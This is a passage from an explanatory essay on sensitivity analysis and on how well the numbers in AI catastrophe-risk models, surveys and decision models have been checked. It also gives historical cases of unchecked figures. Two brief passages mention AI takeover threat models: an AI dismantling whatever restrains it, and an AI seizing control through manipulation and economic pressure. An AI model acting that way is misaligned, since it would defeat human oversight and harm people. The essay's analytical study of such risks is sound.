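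Even the large gap between FRI's two groups affects only some decisions. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high". A government that acts on any risk above 0.1% would act on either the sceptics' final median of 0.12% or the other group's 20%. But the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model should go ahead with transformative AI only if the risk is below 0.28%. That threshold lies between the two medians, so the planner's choice depends on which one it accepts.

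The same goes for efficiency progress, the most important input in Tadepalli's model. Tadepalli suggests that a government worried about an explosion could cap efficiency progress, since holding the efficiency returns at 1 or below rules out an explosion in the model. Suppose an explosion would do 100 units of harm and the cap would do 10. An explosion happens in 49% of draws, so the government should impose the cap. If it could first learn the true rate of efficiency progress, it would drop the cap in the slowest fifth of cases, where an explosion never happens, and avoid 10 units of harm. Knowing the rate is therefore worth about 2 units. If the cap would do only 1 unit of harm, knowing the rate is worth about 0.2. A study that costs more than that isn't worth commissioning, even though efficiency progress has a Sobol index of 0.45 in both cases.

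## Testing the model's structure and missing inputs

Tornado charts, Sobol indices and the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) all measure how a model's results respond to the inputs it includes. An input that the modeller left out can't be varied, so it never appears in a ranking, however important it is.

In the invented safety programme example, the funder valued the programme at 1000 × p × e, which averaged 10, and so preferred it to an alternative worth 8. But other donors might pay for a share u of the same work anyway, in which case the funder's money adds only 1000 × p × e × (1 − u). If u is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, the programme is worth 7.5 on average, and the funder should choose the alternative. Better estimates of p and e would not reveal the mistake, because the original formula leaves out u, which is the same as assuming it is 0.

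A model can also have the right inputs but the wrong form. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes an example from Yucca Mountain, a proposed US site for burying radioactive waste. The safety model combined 286 smaller models, and the modellers let the speed at which water seeps down through the rock vary between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found that a chlorine isotope from atmospheric nuclear tests had reached the depth of the planned repository, so water must have got there within decades, at about three metres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but it has cracks. A sensitivity analysis that only varied the speed within the modellers' range couldn't have found the error.

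Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, suggest a quick check for omissions. They imagine two people arguing about whether a rocket will reach the Moon. One thinks it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stays still cannot be used to judge that argument, however accurate its figure for the rocket's speed. An analyst should list what each side's argument depends on and make sure the model can represent it. Jones's spending model cannot represent the objection that safety research could speed up dangerous AI, because in that model spending can never raise the risk.

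The check finds only omissions that somebody has already argued about, and a model may need many features to pass it. Kovarik and colleagues apply it to the claim that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would end in human extinction. A suitable model would need to include, among other things, an AI that can take apart nearly anything around it, including whatever is supposed to restrain it. They suspect that a model with all the necessary features may be too complicated to analyse with current methods.

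### Rebuilding the model in another form

A more thorough test is to rebuild the model in a different form with the same numbers and see whether the answer changes. The person who surveyed 42 forum readers about Carlsmith's six steps did this in an entry for Open Philanthropy's contest. With the survey's average answers, a chain like Carlsmith's gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from an AI that people can't control. But the chain has no dates, so it can't account for events that would prevent the catastrophe if they happened first.

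The new model is a Monte Carlo simulation that draws dates for the stages from the survey answers and records which outcome comes first: an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war. It keeps the probability of each step at its average, so that only the structure differs. With this change, the risk fell to 6.7%.

The median dates in the survey were 2054 to 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for a solution to alignment. A model that uses only the medians always puts the solution a few years after the catastrophe. But respondents disagreed widely about both dates, and about 20% expected the solution first.

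A change of this size could alter a decision. The Future Fund set its lower threshold at 7%, also assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The chain gives a risk above that threshold and the race gives one below it, although both use the same survey.

The lower figure isn't necessarily the better one. The race optimistically treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk at once. Some of the missing probability has also moved to other disasters, so that part of the drop doesn't make people safer. The author thinks each form suits different questions. For example, the race can show the effect of AI arriving later, which the chain can't. In the race, delaying AI's invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk.

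More broadly, the author claims that work on parameters had outpaced work on structure. One person's search of three forums, now a few years old, found many ways of estimating the parameters of AI risk, such as expert surveys and prediction markets, but only one published structure, Carlsmith's. Jones, Tadepalli and SaferAI have since built models with quite different forms, but they built them to answer other questions, so the models are little help in checking Carlsmith's chain.

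An analyst who has several versions of a model can combine them in one simulation. *Sensitivity Analysis* (Tarantola, Aleksovska and colleagues, 2026), a guide to teaching the subject, recommends doing this with inputs called triggers, which select one version of a formula in each run. The analyst can then calculate a Sobol index and EVPPI for the choice of structure, as for any other input.

Suppose, for example, that the chain and the race are equally likely to be right, and that a programme gains one unit of value for every percentage point by which the risk exceeds 7% and loses one for every point below. The average risk is 8.25%, so the programme is worth 1.25 units. Learning which version is right is worth only 0.15 units, because it would spare the funder a loss of 0.3 units half the time. The structure changes the decision, but 6.7% is so close to the threshold that the wrong choice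 would lose the funder very little.

### Steps that share a cause

A model's structure includes how its inputs depend on one another. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a 50% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance of both is 25%. If they share a cause, the chance of both can be as high as 50%. It is 50% if, for example, alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and both steps occur when it is hard but neither occurs when it is easy.

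The effect grows with the number of steps. Every step in this table has a 50% chance overall.

| How the steps are related | Chance of two steps | Chance of six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 1.6% |
| Each is 80% likely if alignment is hard, 20% if it is easy | 34% | 13% |
| All happen if alignment is hard, none if it is easy | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying is still correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. In the middle row, the first step makes it more likely that alignment is hard, which raises the chance of the second step to 68%, so the product is 50% × 68% = 34%. It would be wrong to use 50% again for the second step. Carlsmith defined his probabilities correctly, but readers who put in their own numbers can easily forget to account for the earlier steps.

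Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues describe the effects of this error in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, firms packed as many as 2,000 mortgages into a single security and priced it with a formula that used a correlation to represent how likely two borrowers were to default together. They had estimated the correlation from a short period of rising house prices, when joint defaults were rare. Once prices fell, the formula stopped working. Checking the mortgages one by one wouldn't have revealed the problem.

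An analyst can test whether dependence between inputs matters by running the model with no correlation, a moderate one and the strongest plausible one. If the decision changes, the correlation is itself a key number, and somebody should check it. The choice of software also matters. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) warn in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* that the most widely used ways of estimating Sobol indices can't handle dependent inputs, though newer ones can.

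### Whether more steps mean a lower answer

Some critics of Carlsmith's method think that breaking a claim into many steps artificially lowers its estimated probability, which they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People are often reluctant to give very high probabilities, and multiplying the steps together compounds that caution. If six steps each have a true chance of 90%, the chance of all six is 53%, but someone who cautiously writes 80% for each gets 26%. Carlsmith acknowledged that a single chain also leaves out catastrophes in which one of the steps is false.

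Carlsmith replied that refusing to break up a claim is also dangerous, because it can hide how many separate things have to be true. He didn't think abandoning such breakdowns would solve the problem. A forecaster in the same discussion agreed that breaking questions down is useful, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, but the longest chain the forecaster remembered using had four steps.

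Carlsmith doubted that catastrophes outside his chain make up more than about half of the total risk. That limit is loose, because if they did make up half, the total would be about 10% instead of 5%.

Both sides describe real errors, and an analyst can look for them by writing the argument the other way round. Suppose humanity survives only if six things go right, each with an 80% chance. The chance of survival is then 26%, and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. The same six figures gave a 26% chance of catastrophe when they described things that had to go wrong. Anyone who finds both lists plausible holds inconsistent beliefs and has to work out which steps are wrong, rather than simply adopt the more pessimistic version.

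It also helps to check concrete scenarios against each premise in turn. Researchers at a workshop on Carlsmith's model did this and had trouble with the fourth premise, which requires more than $1 trillion of damage. An AI could take over through manipulation and economic pressure without first causing damage on that scale. Giving this scenario a separate path in the model would be clearer than adjusting the premise's 65% probability to account for it.

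### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance of two things together is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

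P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A risk report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that a catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if it were. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the reported figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva. A physicist had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would create a black hole that destroys the Earth, but nobody can be that sure of an argument.

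The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine an argument that an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, was safe. Its estimate for the risk of one kind of disaster was below two in a billion a year, but the argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

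Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for the collider's safety after it had been running for five years. The case relied partly on the fact that natural particle collisions hadn't destroyed the Earth. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone alive to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived. They repaired the argument and still got a very low risk.

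The hardest quantity to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. If it is one in a million in the example, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. When nobody can estimate it, an analyst can work out how low it would have to be for the total risk to be acceptable. Ord and colleagues did this for the LHC, using an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk has to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. A reviewer can then ask whether anyone has a good reason to believe it is that low.

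A second argument helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the example, two independent arguments that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would both be flawed only one time in a million, and the total risk would drop to about two in a billion. Carlsmith's three-premise version adds much less, because he chose the numbers for both versions.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The formula still applies, but with probabilities this large, a flaw in the argument can raise or lower the answer. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 5% and has a 30% chance of being flawed. If the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed, the total is 3.8%. If it is 20%, the total is 9.5%. Adjusting an AI risk estimate for possible flaws therefore requires both the chance of a flaw and some idea of what the risk would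 be without the argument.

The correction is larger for someone whose model gives a low risk. Suppose the model gives 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that it is badly wrong and the risk is really 5%. The total is then 0.59%, above the 0.28% at which the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model should stop. The correction applies to a model's output. A forecaster's overall judgement may already allow for error, in which case correcting it again would count the same doubt twice.

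### Sensitivity auditing

Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues propose a wider check called sensitivity auditing, which covers the people who made a model and how they use it, as well as the model itself. The auditor looks for signs that someone chose the conclusion first, for assumptions that nobody wrote down, and for input ranges narrowed to make the result look more certain. The audit also involves finding the sensitive assumptions before critics do, making the work reproducible, checking that the model answers the right question, and varying all the assumptions together.

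One example is a Dutch government estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. Researchers found 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of them unstated, and asked a workshop of experts to rank them by influence on the result. The experts ranked the assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all as the most influential. The ministry had asked for a calculation that took this as given, so varying the inputs could not test it. The workshop also found that the most problematic assumptions were in figures the modellers had taken from other disciplines. An auditor of an AI risk model should likewise check the origins of any numbers taken from elsewhere, such as the value of a life or the results of a survey.

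Many published sensitivity analyses don't vary even their stated inputs properly. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. Of the sensitivity analyses they found, 42% varied only one input at a time. This is adequate when a model is linear, but they could confirm linearity for only 7% of the models, and 61% were clearly nonlinear.

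Testing a model by changing one input at a time misses most of the possible combinations of values. If a model has ten inputs, every combination is a point in a ten-dimensional cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills only 0.25% of it. All the corners, where several inputs are extreme together, lie outside the sphere.

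The 42% figure may understate the problem, since the search covered only papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords. Those papers date from 2012 to 2017, but Kozlova and Yeomans more recently reviewed 131 papers on real options, a method of valuing investments that managers can delay or abandon, and found that most also relied on varying one input at a time. Nobody seems to have done a comparable count for models of AI risk, though Jones's work and the forum survey both went further by using simulations.

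### Deciding without a distribution

Sometimes analysts can't defend any distribution for an important input, and experts can't agree even on a rough range. Sobol indices and EVPPIs then have little meaning, because they would change with every analyst's guess. Analysts can still use the model to find the values at which the best option changes and to check whether one option is better at every plausible value. They can also run it on thousands of combinations of inputs and compare the inputs in runs where a policy fails with those in runs where it succeeds. This shows the conditions under which the policy tends to fail, but not how likely those conditions are.

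Robust decision methods are used with this kind of information to find an option that does acceptably well across many scenarios, instead of the one with the best average. An option's regret in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best option for that scenario. One robust method, minimax regret, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The table applies it to the funder's original choice.

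| Scenario | Programme's value | Alternative's value | Regret from the programme | Regret from the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| e = 0.2, p = 5% | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| e = 0.2, p = 15% | 30 | 8 | 0 | 22 |

The largest regret is 8 for the programme and 22 for the alternative, so the rule selects the programme without using any probabilities. If the funder can divide the money and returns stay constant, putting about 73% into the programme lowers the largest regret to 5.9.

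But the answer depends on which scenarios are in the table. If the programme could backfire and do 20 units of harm, its largest regret would rise to 28, and the rule would favour the alternative for an undivided budget, however unlikely the backfire was. Robust methods don't use probabilities, but they are as vulnerable as any other method to a missing scenario. Leaving out scenarios because they seem far-fetched is also a rough judgement about probability.

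Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach to AI policy in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for AGI in the same way. Because a fixed plan may soon be out of date, they emphasise most the ability to change course, and they want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider. Two of their examples are AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI automating more than half of AI research.

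This works best for decisions that a government can reverse or build up in stages. It helps less with a single irreversible choice, such as whether to release a dangerous system that nobody could recall, because there may be no time to react to a warning. The triggers also need regular review. AI has advanced quickly since Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, and a government that adopts their example triggers should first check whether AI has already met them.

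## Recording how much checking each number has had

To tell which numbers need review, an analyst has to record how much checking each one has had, in a form they can compare with its decision weight. They need both because a number that strongly influences the decision may already be well checked, and a shaky number may not affect the decision.

### What to ask about each number

An analyst should first find out whether somebody measured the number, elicited it from experts, assumed it or borrowed it from another work. The analyst should trace a borrowed number to its first appearance, since it can change as one work cites another. Hazem's 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe, for example, was 25% in the source credited for it.

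The record should then name anyone outside the team who has examined this particular number, not just reviewed the report. Chevalier's published comment on Jones's safety spending paper, for example, is about the value of a life, so it doesn't count as a check on Jones's effectiveness figures.

An independent re-estimate, in which someone works out the same quantity from different data or by a different method, preferably before seeing the first answer, is better than a review. The record should also show how far apart the estimates are. The four figures for AI efficiency progress that Tadepalli combined range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, which is a reason for more work even though several teams have studied the question.

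Finally, the analyst should note when the data were collected, because that can be years before publication and a forecast about AI can become outdated in two years.

A simple scale makes the answers easier to compare:

| Grade | Checking by people outside the team |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody seems to have examined the number |
| 1 | Someone has questioned it but offered no other value |
| 2 | Someone has traced its source or repeated the calculation |
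| 3 | Someone has estimated the same or nearly the same quantity independently |
| 4 | Several independent estimates agree, or later events have confirmed it |

Grades 0 to 3 measure how much a number has been checked, so a number can get a 3 even if the estimates of it contradict each other. A 0 means only that the analyst found no check, so it helps to note where they looked.

### The pedigree matrix

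The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz published a more detailed system, NUSAP, in 1990. The name stands for the five things it records about a number: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For Jones's baseline risk, the numeral is 1, the unit is the percentage chance of extinction, and the spread is 0 to 2. The assessment is a short judgement of how reliable the figure is. The pedigree is a grade for the method and support behind the figure.

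To grade the pedigree, experts score the number from 0 to 4 on several criteria. The criteria vary between applications, but this is a typical set:

| Score | Closeness to the quantity needed | Evidence | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The same quantity | Large sample of direct measurements | Best available practice | Compared with independent measurements of the same quantity |
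| 3 | A good substitute | Small sample of direct measurements | Reliable and widely accepted | Compared with independent measurements of a related quantity |
| 2 | Well correlated | Derived from a model | Acceptable, but experts disagree about it | Compared with measurements that aren't independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess | Preliminary | Weak and indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Speculation | No visible method | None |

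Economists have studied the pay of workers in dangerous jobs for decades, but the risks those workers face are small and fall on individuals, so the value of a life might score 2, 3, 3 and 2. The effectiveness of AI safety spending would probably not score above 1 on any of the four.

People often average the scores and divide by four to get a strength between 0 and 1. The average can hide a serious weakness, so it's safer to keep the separate scores too. A number with scores of 4, 4, 0 and 0 gets the same strength as one with four 2s, even though the first number has had no validation.

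Pedigree and scrutiny are related but different. Only the validation column comes close to recording whether outsiders have checked the number. A laboratory can publish a careful measurement that nobody repeats, and a number that hundreds of people have criticized can still be a guess.

NUSAP's diagnostic diagram plots each parameter's influence on the result against the strength of its pedigree. The parameters to worry about have high influence and low strength. The influence axis usually shows how much a parameter contributes to the uncertainty of the output, much as a Sobol index does. For a decision, it is better to plot the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) on that axis.

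Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues tried this on TIMER, a Dutch model of world energy use that researchers used to build scenarios of carbon dioxide emissions. They first ran a sensitivity analysis to find the most influential of the model's hundreds of inputs, then asked energy experts at a workshop to score the pedigree of those inputs. Narrowing the list made the workshop feasible, since no group of experts could have discussed every input. The model's emissions depended most on population and economic growth, changes in the mix of industries, the rate at which technologies get cheaper with experience, the cost of fossil fuels and renewables, and improvements in energy efficiency.

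Experts often give the same input different scores, so van der Sluijs and colleagues recorded the disagreement as well as the average. The Dutch study of power lines and childhood leukaemia used a related method to grade assumptions.

### The 75% in a worked example

Two economics papers from November 2026 use a 75% probability of AI catastrophe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes how long the United States and a rival could keep up an agreement to pause AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines why competing laboratories develop AI faster than they would under a common rule.

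Both papers take the figure from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of "tentative proposals" for regulation that AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, posted in August 2026. In its worked example, AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. The probability would be about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

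Gan says openly that these figures are judgements and that the numbers in the model "describe a scenario; they are not estimates". Gan also treats 75% as the upper end of a range, with 25% as a lower case. The original source is therefore one group's judgement about an example, but a reader who sees the same number in a blog post and two academic papers could easily think that three sources support it.

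What the model does with the two probabilities is less obvious. Gan converts a probability P into a cumulative hazard H, a measure of danger that adds up over time:

H = −ln(1 − P)

A probability of 75% gives a hazard of 1.39 and one of 40% gives 0.51, so the regulation in the example removes about 63% of the hazard. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause with continued safety research would achieve the same reduction, and fits the productivity of safety research to match. A year of research then cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. The effectiveness of safety research, which has so little evidence behind it in other models, is derived here from two probability judgements and the assumption about a pause.

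The lower case doesn't test this, because it changes the level of danger but not the effectiveness of safety work. Gan reduces the 75% to 25% and the 40% to 10%, choosing the 10% so that the regulation still removes the same share of the hazard.

Gan also varies the other inputs separately, and those results suggest that the 40% needs checking at least as much as the 75%. The model assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research, so there must be some strength of competition that would make them choose to. There is one for any full-speed probability above about 12%, so the 75% could be much lower. But the 40% can rise only to about 49%, so if regulation were slightly less effective than in the example, the model could no longer explain the race.

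The 75% still matters for some conclusions. Gan's laboratories race because they compete for a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the risk it creates. How much each cause explains depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule when the full-speed probability is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. A government deciding which cause to tackle first would want to know which probability is closer to the truth.

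Counting citations would misrepresent how much scrutiny the 75% has had. Both papers cite it without testing it, and because they have the same author and share a model, they aren't two separate decisions to trust it. Citations also usually attach to a whole work, so someone who cites the AI Futures Project's post for its policy proposals adds to the count without having looked at the worked example. It would be more useful to count the people who have traced, recalculated or re-estimated the number, and for the 75% there seem to be none.

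Gan has published a replication package and a web page where anyone can run the model. These make the calculations easy to check, but replicating them would not test the 75% figure they start from.

### The AI Impacts survey

The best-known figures for AI risk come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. Jones cites its 2023 survey for his estimate of the risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that survey's results from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each received one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

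| Cause or period in the question | Responses in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row shouldn't be higher than the first, because a catastrophe from losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning loss of control seems to have raised the answers. An analyst who writes "5% to 10%" is therefore reporting an effect of wording, not uncertainty about the risk. The disagreement between respondents is much wider, with the middle half of the answers in the first row spanning 19 percentage points.

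The choice between median and mean matters more than the choice of question. A funder who wants the highest expected value and gives every respondent equal weight should use the mean, which is about three times the median in the first row.

Critics have attacked both the sample and the questions. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its future. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who turned down an invitation, complained that many of the questions came from the viewpoint of people already concerned about extinction. For one question about long-run effects, respondents did have to assume that AI able to outperform humans at every task would exist at some point.

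Grace and colleagues offered $50 for taking part and said little in the invitation about the survey's content, to reduce the topic's influence on who answered. They also varied the wording of the questions, which made it possible to see the effect of mentioning loss of control.

The response rate was low, but even if every researcher who didn't reply thought the risk was zero, the mean across everyone invited would be about 2.4%. In Jones's model, the first dollar of safety spending pays for itself if the risk is above 0.33%, so even this extreme correction would change how much to spend but not whether to spend anything.

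A larger sample can't settle the bigger question of whether AI researchers can predict this sort of event. In a pedigree matrix, 1,321 opinions about extinction still count as educated guesses. The 2022 survey put the first question to only 149 people and got the same median of 5%. This shows that the method gives repeatable results, but the same team used the same wording both times, and the agreement isn't evidence that the researchers are right.

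Newer surveys help a little. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts who know least about AI safety are the least worried. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, in which case the AI Impacts medians are probably too low. Or people who are already worried may choose to learn about it, in which case the finding gives no reason to adjust the medians.

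*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the first question to the audience of a talk at Harvard. The median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the question added the word "unimpeded" to describe AI development, respondents picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years of AI progress had passed. Because of these differences, the result can't show whether AI researchers have changed their minds.

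The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is more promising as a check. The institute asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. This event is easier to recognise than "severe disempowerment", and the institute surveys its expert panel repeatedly, so changes over time will be easier to interpret. The answers won't be interchangeable with the AI Impacts figures, because a catastrophe can kill 10% of people without causing extinction, and AI could permanently disempower humanity without killing anybody.

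### Bostrom's timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch an AI far more capable than humans if only the interests of people alive today count. Waiting gives safety research time to lower the risk that the AI kills everyone, but people keep dying of age and disease in the meantime, and a successful superintelligence could perhaps prevent those deaths.

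People alive today have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom assumes that success would raise this to 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk. This holds for any risk below 97%. Bostrom doesn't present this as an acceptable level of risk, because the comparison leaves out a great deal, including the option of waiting.

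His simplest model with waiting implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The rate of safety progress, k, is 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. P* is the level of risk at which the life expectancy gained by waiting one more day for safety research equals the life expectancy lost to ordinary deaths that day. With these inputs, P* is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% takes 8 months to fall that far, and one that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years.

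Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, where readers examined it closely. One of them wrote new code for the model and found a mistake in a table. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years. The reader got 31.4 years, and the formula above gives the same result.

The same reader tested the moral assumption. If people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, the wait for a starting risk of 20% grows from 8 months to 11 years. Several other readers also thought that caring only about existing people largely determines the answer. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view as a complete account of ethics, but thinks its implications are worth finding out.

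Another reader complained that the 1,400 years seemed arbitrary, and that a figure of a million or a billion would have favoured an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom, who derived the figure from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties, agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. But a higher figure makes little difference. With a million years, the wait for a starting risk of 50% falls only from 9.4 years to 9.1. If success would bring only modest gains, leaving people with 60 years instead of 1,400, the wait rises to 19.5 years.

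The objection most relevant to scrutiny was that ordinary research, or AI short of superintelligence, might find a way to slow ageing. Fewer people would then die during the wait, and Bostrom writes that the best launch date "could be pushed out considerably". He considers a case in which the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as the technology for superintelligence is ready, and finds that the best pause gets longer, though not dramatically unless people discount the future at a low rate. A reader pointed out that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, whereas he models safety progress with a range of speeds, several phases of development and a simulated programme of safety tests. When someone else answered that the paper does cover life extension, the reader replied that it covers how a breakthrough would affect the timing, but not how likely one is.

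Bostrom answered that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that progress so far has been slow. He thought AI might speed up that progress before superintelligence arrives, which would be another reason to pause as late as possible. He also mentioned the danger of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic during the wait. He apologised for not offering any numbers. One reason in the paper to expect no quick change is that new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

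The simple model can show how much an estimate matters. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If medicine immediately halved the death rate, the best wait would rise from 8 months to 6.6 years. If the death rate stayed the same but safety research lowered the risk by 20% a year, the best wait would be 3.2 years, and at 5% a year there would be no reason to wait.

| What the decision-maker learns before choosing a date | Value in years of life expectancy per person |
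|---|---|
| Whether medicine halves the death rate (10% likely) | 3 |
| Whether medicine halves the death rate (50% likely) | 10 |
| Whether the risk falls by 5% or 20% a year (equally likely) | 16 |

These are EVPPIs, and overall life expectancy is a little over 1,100 years in each case. On these assumptions, Bostrom was right to give safety progress more attention. But the reader was also right, because the value of knowing about medicine triples as the chance of a breakthrough rises from 10% to 50%, and the paper doesn't say where in that range the chance lies. The calculation somewhat overstates the value of knowing about medicine, since no treatment could halve the world's death rate overnight.

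### A sample record

The table applies the 0–4 scale to five numbers. The weights belong to different decisions, so they can't be compared across rows. An analyst working on a single decision would give every weight as an EVPPI in the same units.

| Number | Weight in a decision | Origin | Estimates so far | Date | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of safety spending (Jones) | Highest of any single input to whether to spend a small sum: $7.50 per $100 | Assumed | Anything from 0 to 0.99, with no outside estimate | 2025 | 1: Lashkari questioned it |
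| Efficiency progress in AI (Tadepalli) | Sobol index of 0.45; worth 2 units if an explosion costs 100 and preventing it costs 10 | Measured indirectly, from AI prices and training requirements | 0.09 to 1.17 a year | Data from 2012 to 2025 | 3: separate estimates, which disagree |
| Catastrophe probability at full speed (AI Futures Project) | Changes which cause of racing looks larger in Gan's model | Judgement for a worked example | 75%, with 25% as Gan's lower case | 2026 | 0: others have reused it, but nobody seems to have tested it |
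| AI researchers' median risk (AI Impacts) | 5% or 10% makes no difference to whether to spend in Jones's model, but 0.12% would | Elicited | 5% or 10% by wording; 0.12% and 20% in the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups | 2023 | 3: others have asked similar questions, with very different answers |
| Chance that medicine greatly extends life without superintelligence (Bostrom) | 3 to 10 years of life expectancy per person | Not estimated | None in the paper or in Bostrom's reply | 2026 | 1: a reader pointed out the gap |

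## Historical cases of decisive numbers that went unchecked

A number can get a low grade for checking and still be right. In the first four cases below, people relied on a number that turned out to be wrong or very doubtful, and either no outsider had checked it or the people in charge ignored those who had. In the last two, outsiders reviewed the number and their review changed how people used it.

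### The West Coast rail franchise

In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport had to choose a company to run trains between London and Glasgow under a 13-year franchise, which Public Finance's *West Coast rail deal errors ‘to cost taxpayers £50m’* values at £5.5 billion. Companies that run such franchises have little money of their own and can go bankrupt if they promise the government too much. The department therefore wanted each bidder's parent company to commit to a loan, with larger loans for riskier bids. A bidder whose parent refused would drop out.

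The department asked for a £190 million loan from First Group, which it chose in August, and one of £40 million from Virgin, which came second. It had told bidders that it would calculate these loans with a model that simulated each bid in 500 economic scenarios. It would raise the loan until the company went bankrupt in no more than 4.4% of the scenarios.

Sam Laidlaw, a member of the department's board, later led an inquiry into what went wrong. According to the Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), officials had built the model for another purpose, to design payments that would protect the operator if the economy did badly. They made two serious mistakes when they used it for the loans:

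- The model gave its results in 2010 prices, but officials read them as ordinary cash amounts. This understated the loans by nearly 50%.
- The model assumed that a 1% fall in GDP would cut revenue by about 1.4%, while the guidance to bidders used 1.8%. With 1.8%, some of the loans would have had to be two to three times what the department asked for. At the loans it did ask for, the chance of bankruptcy could have been about 30%.

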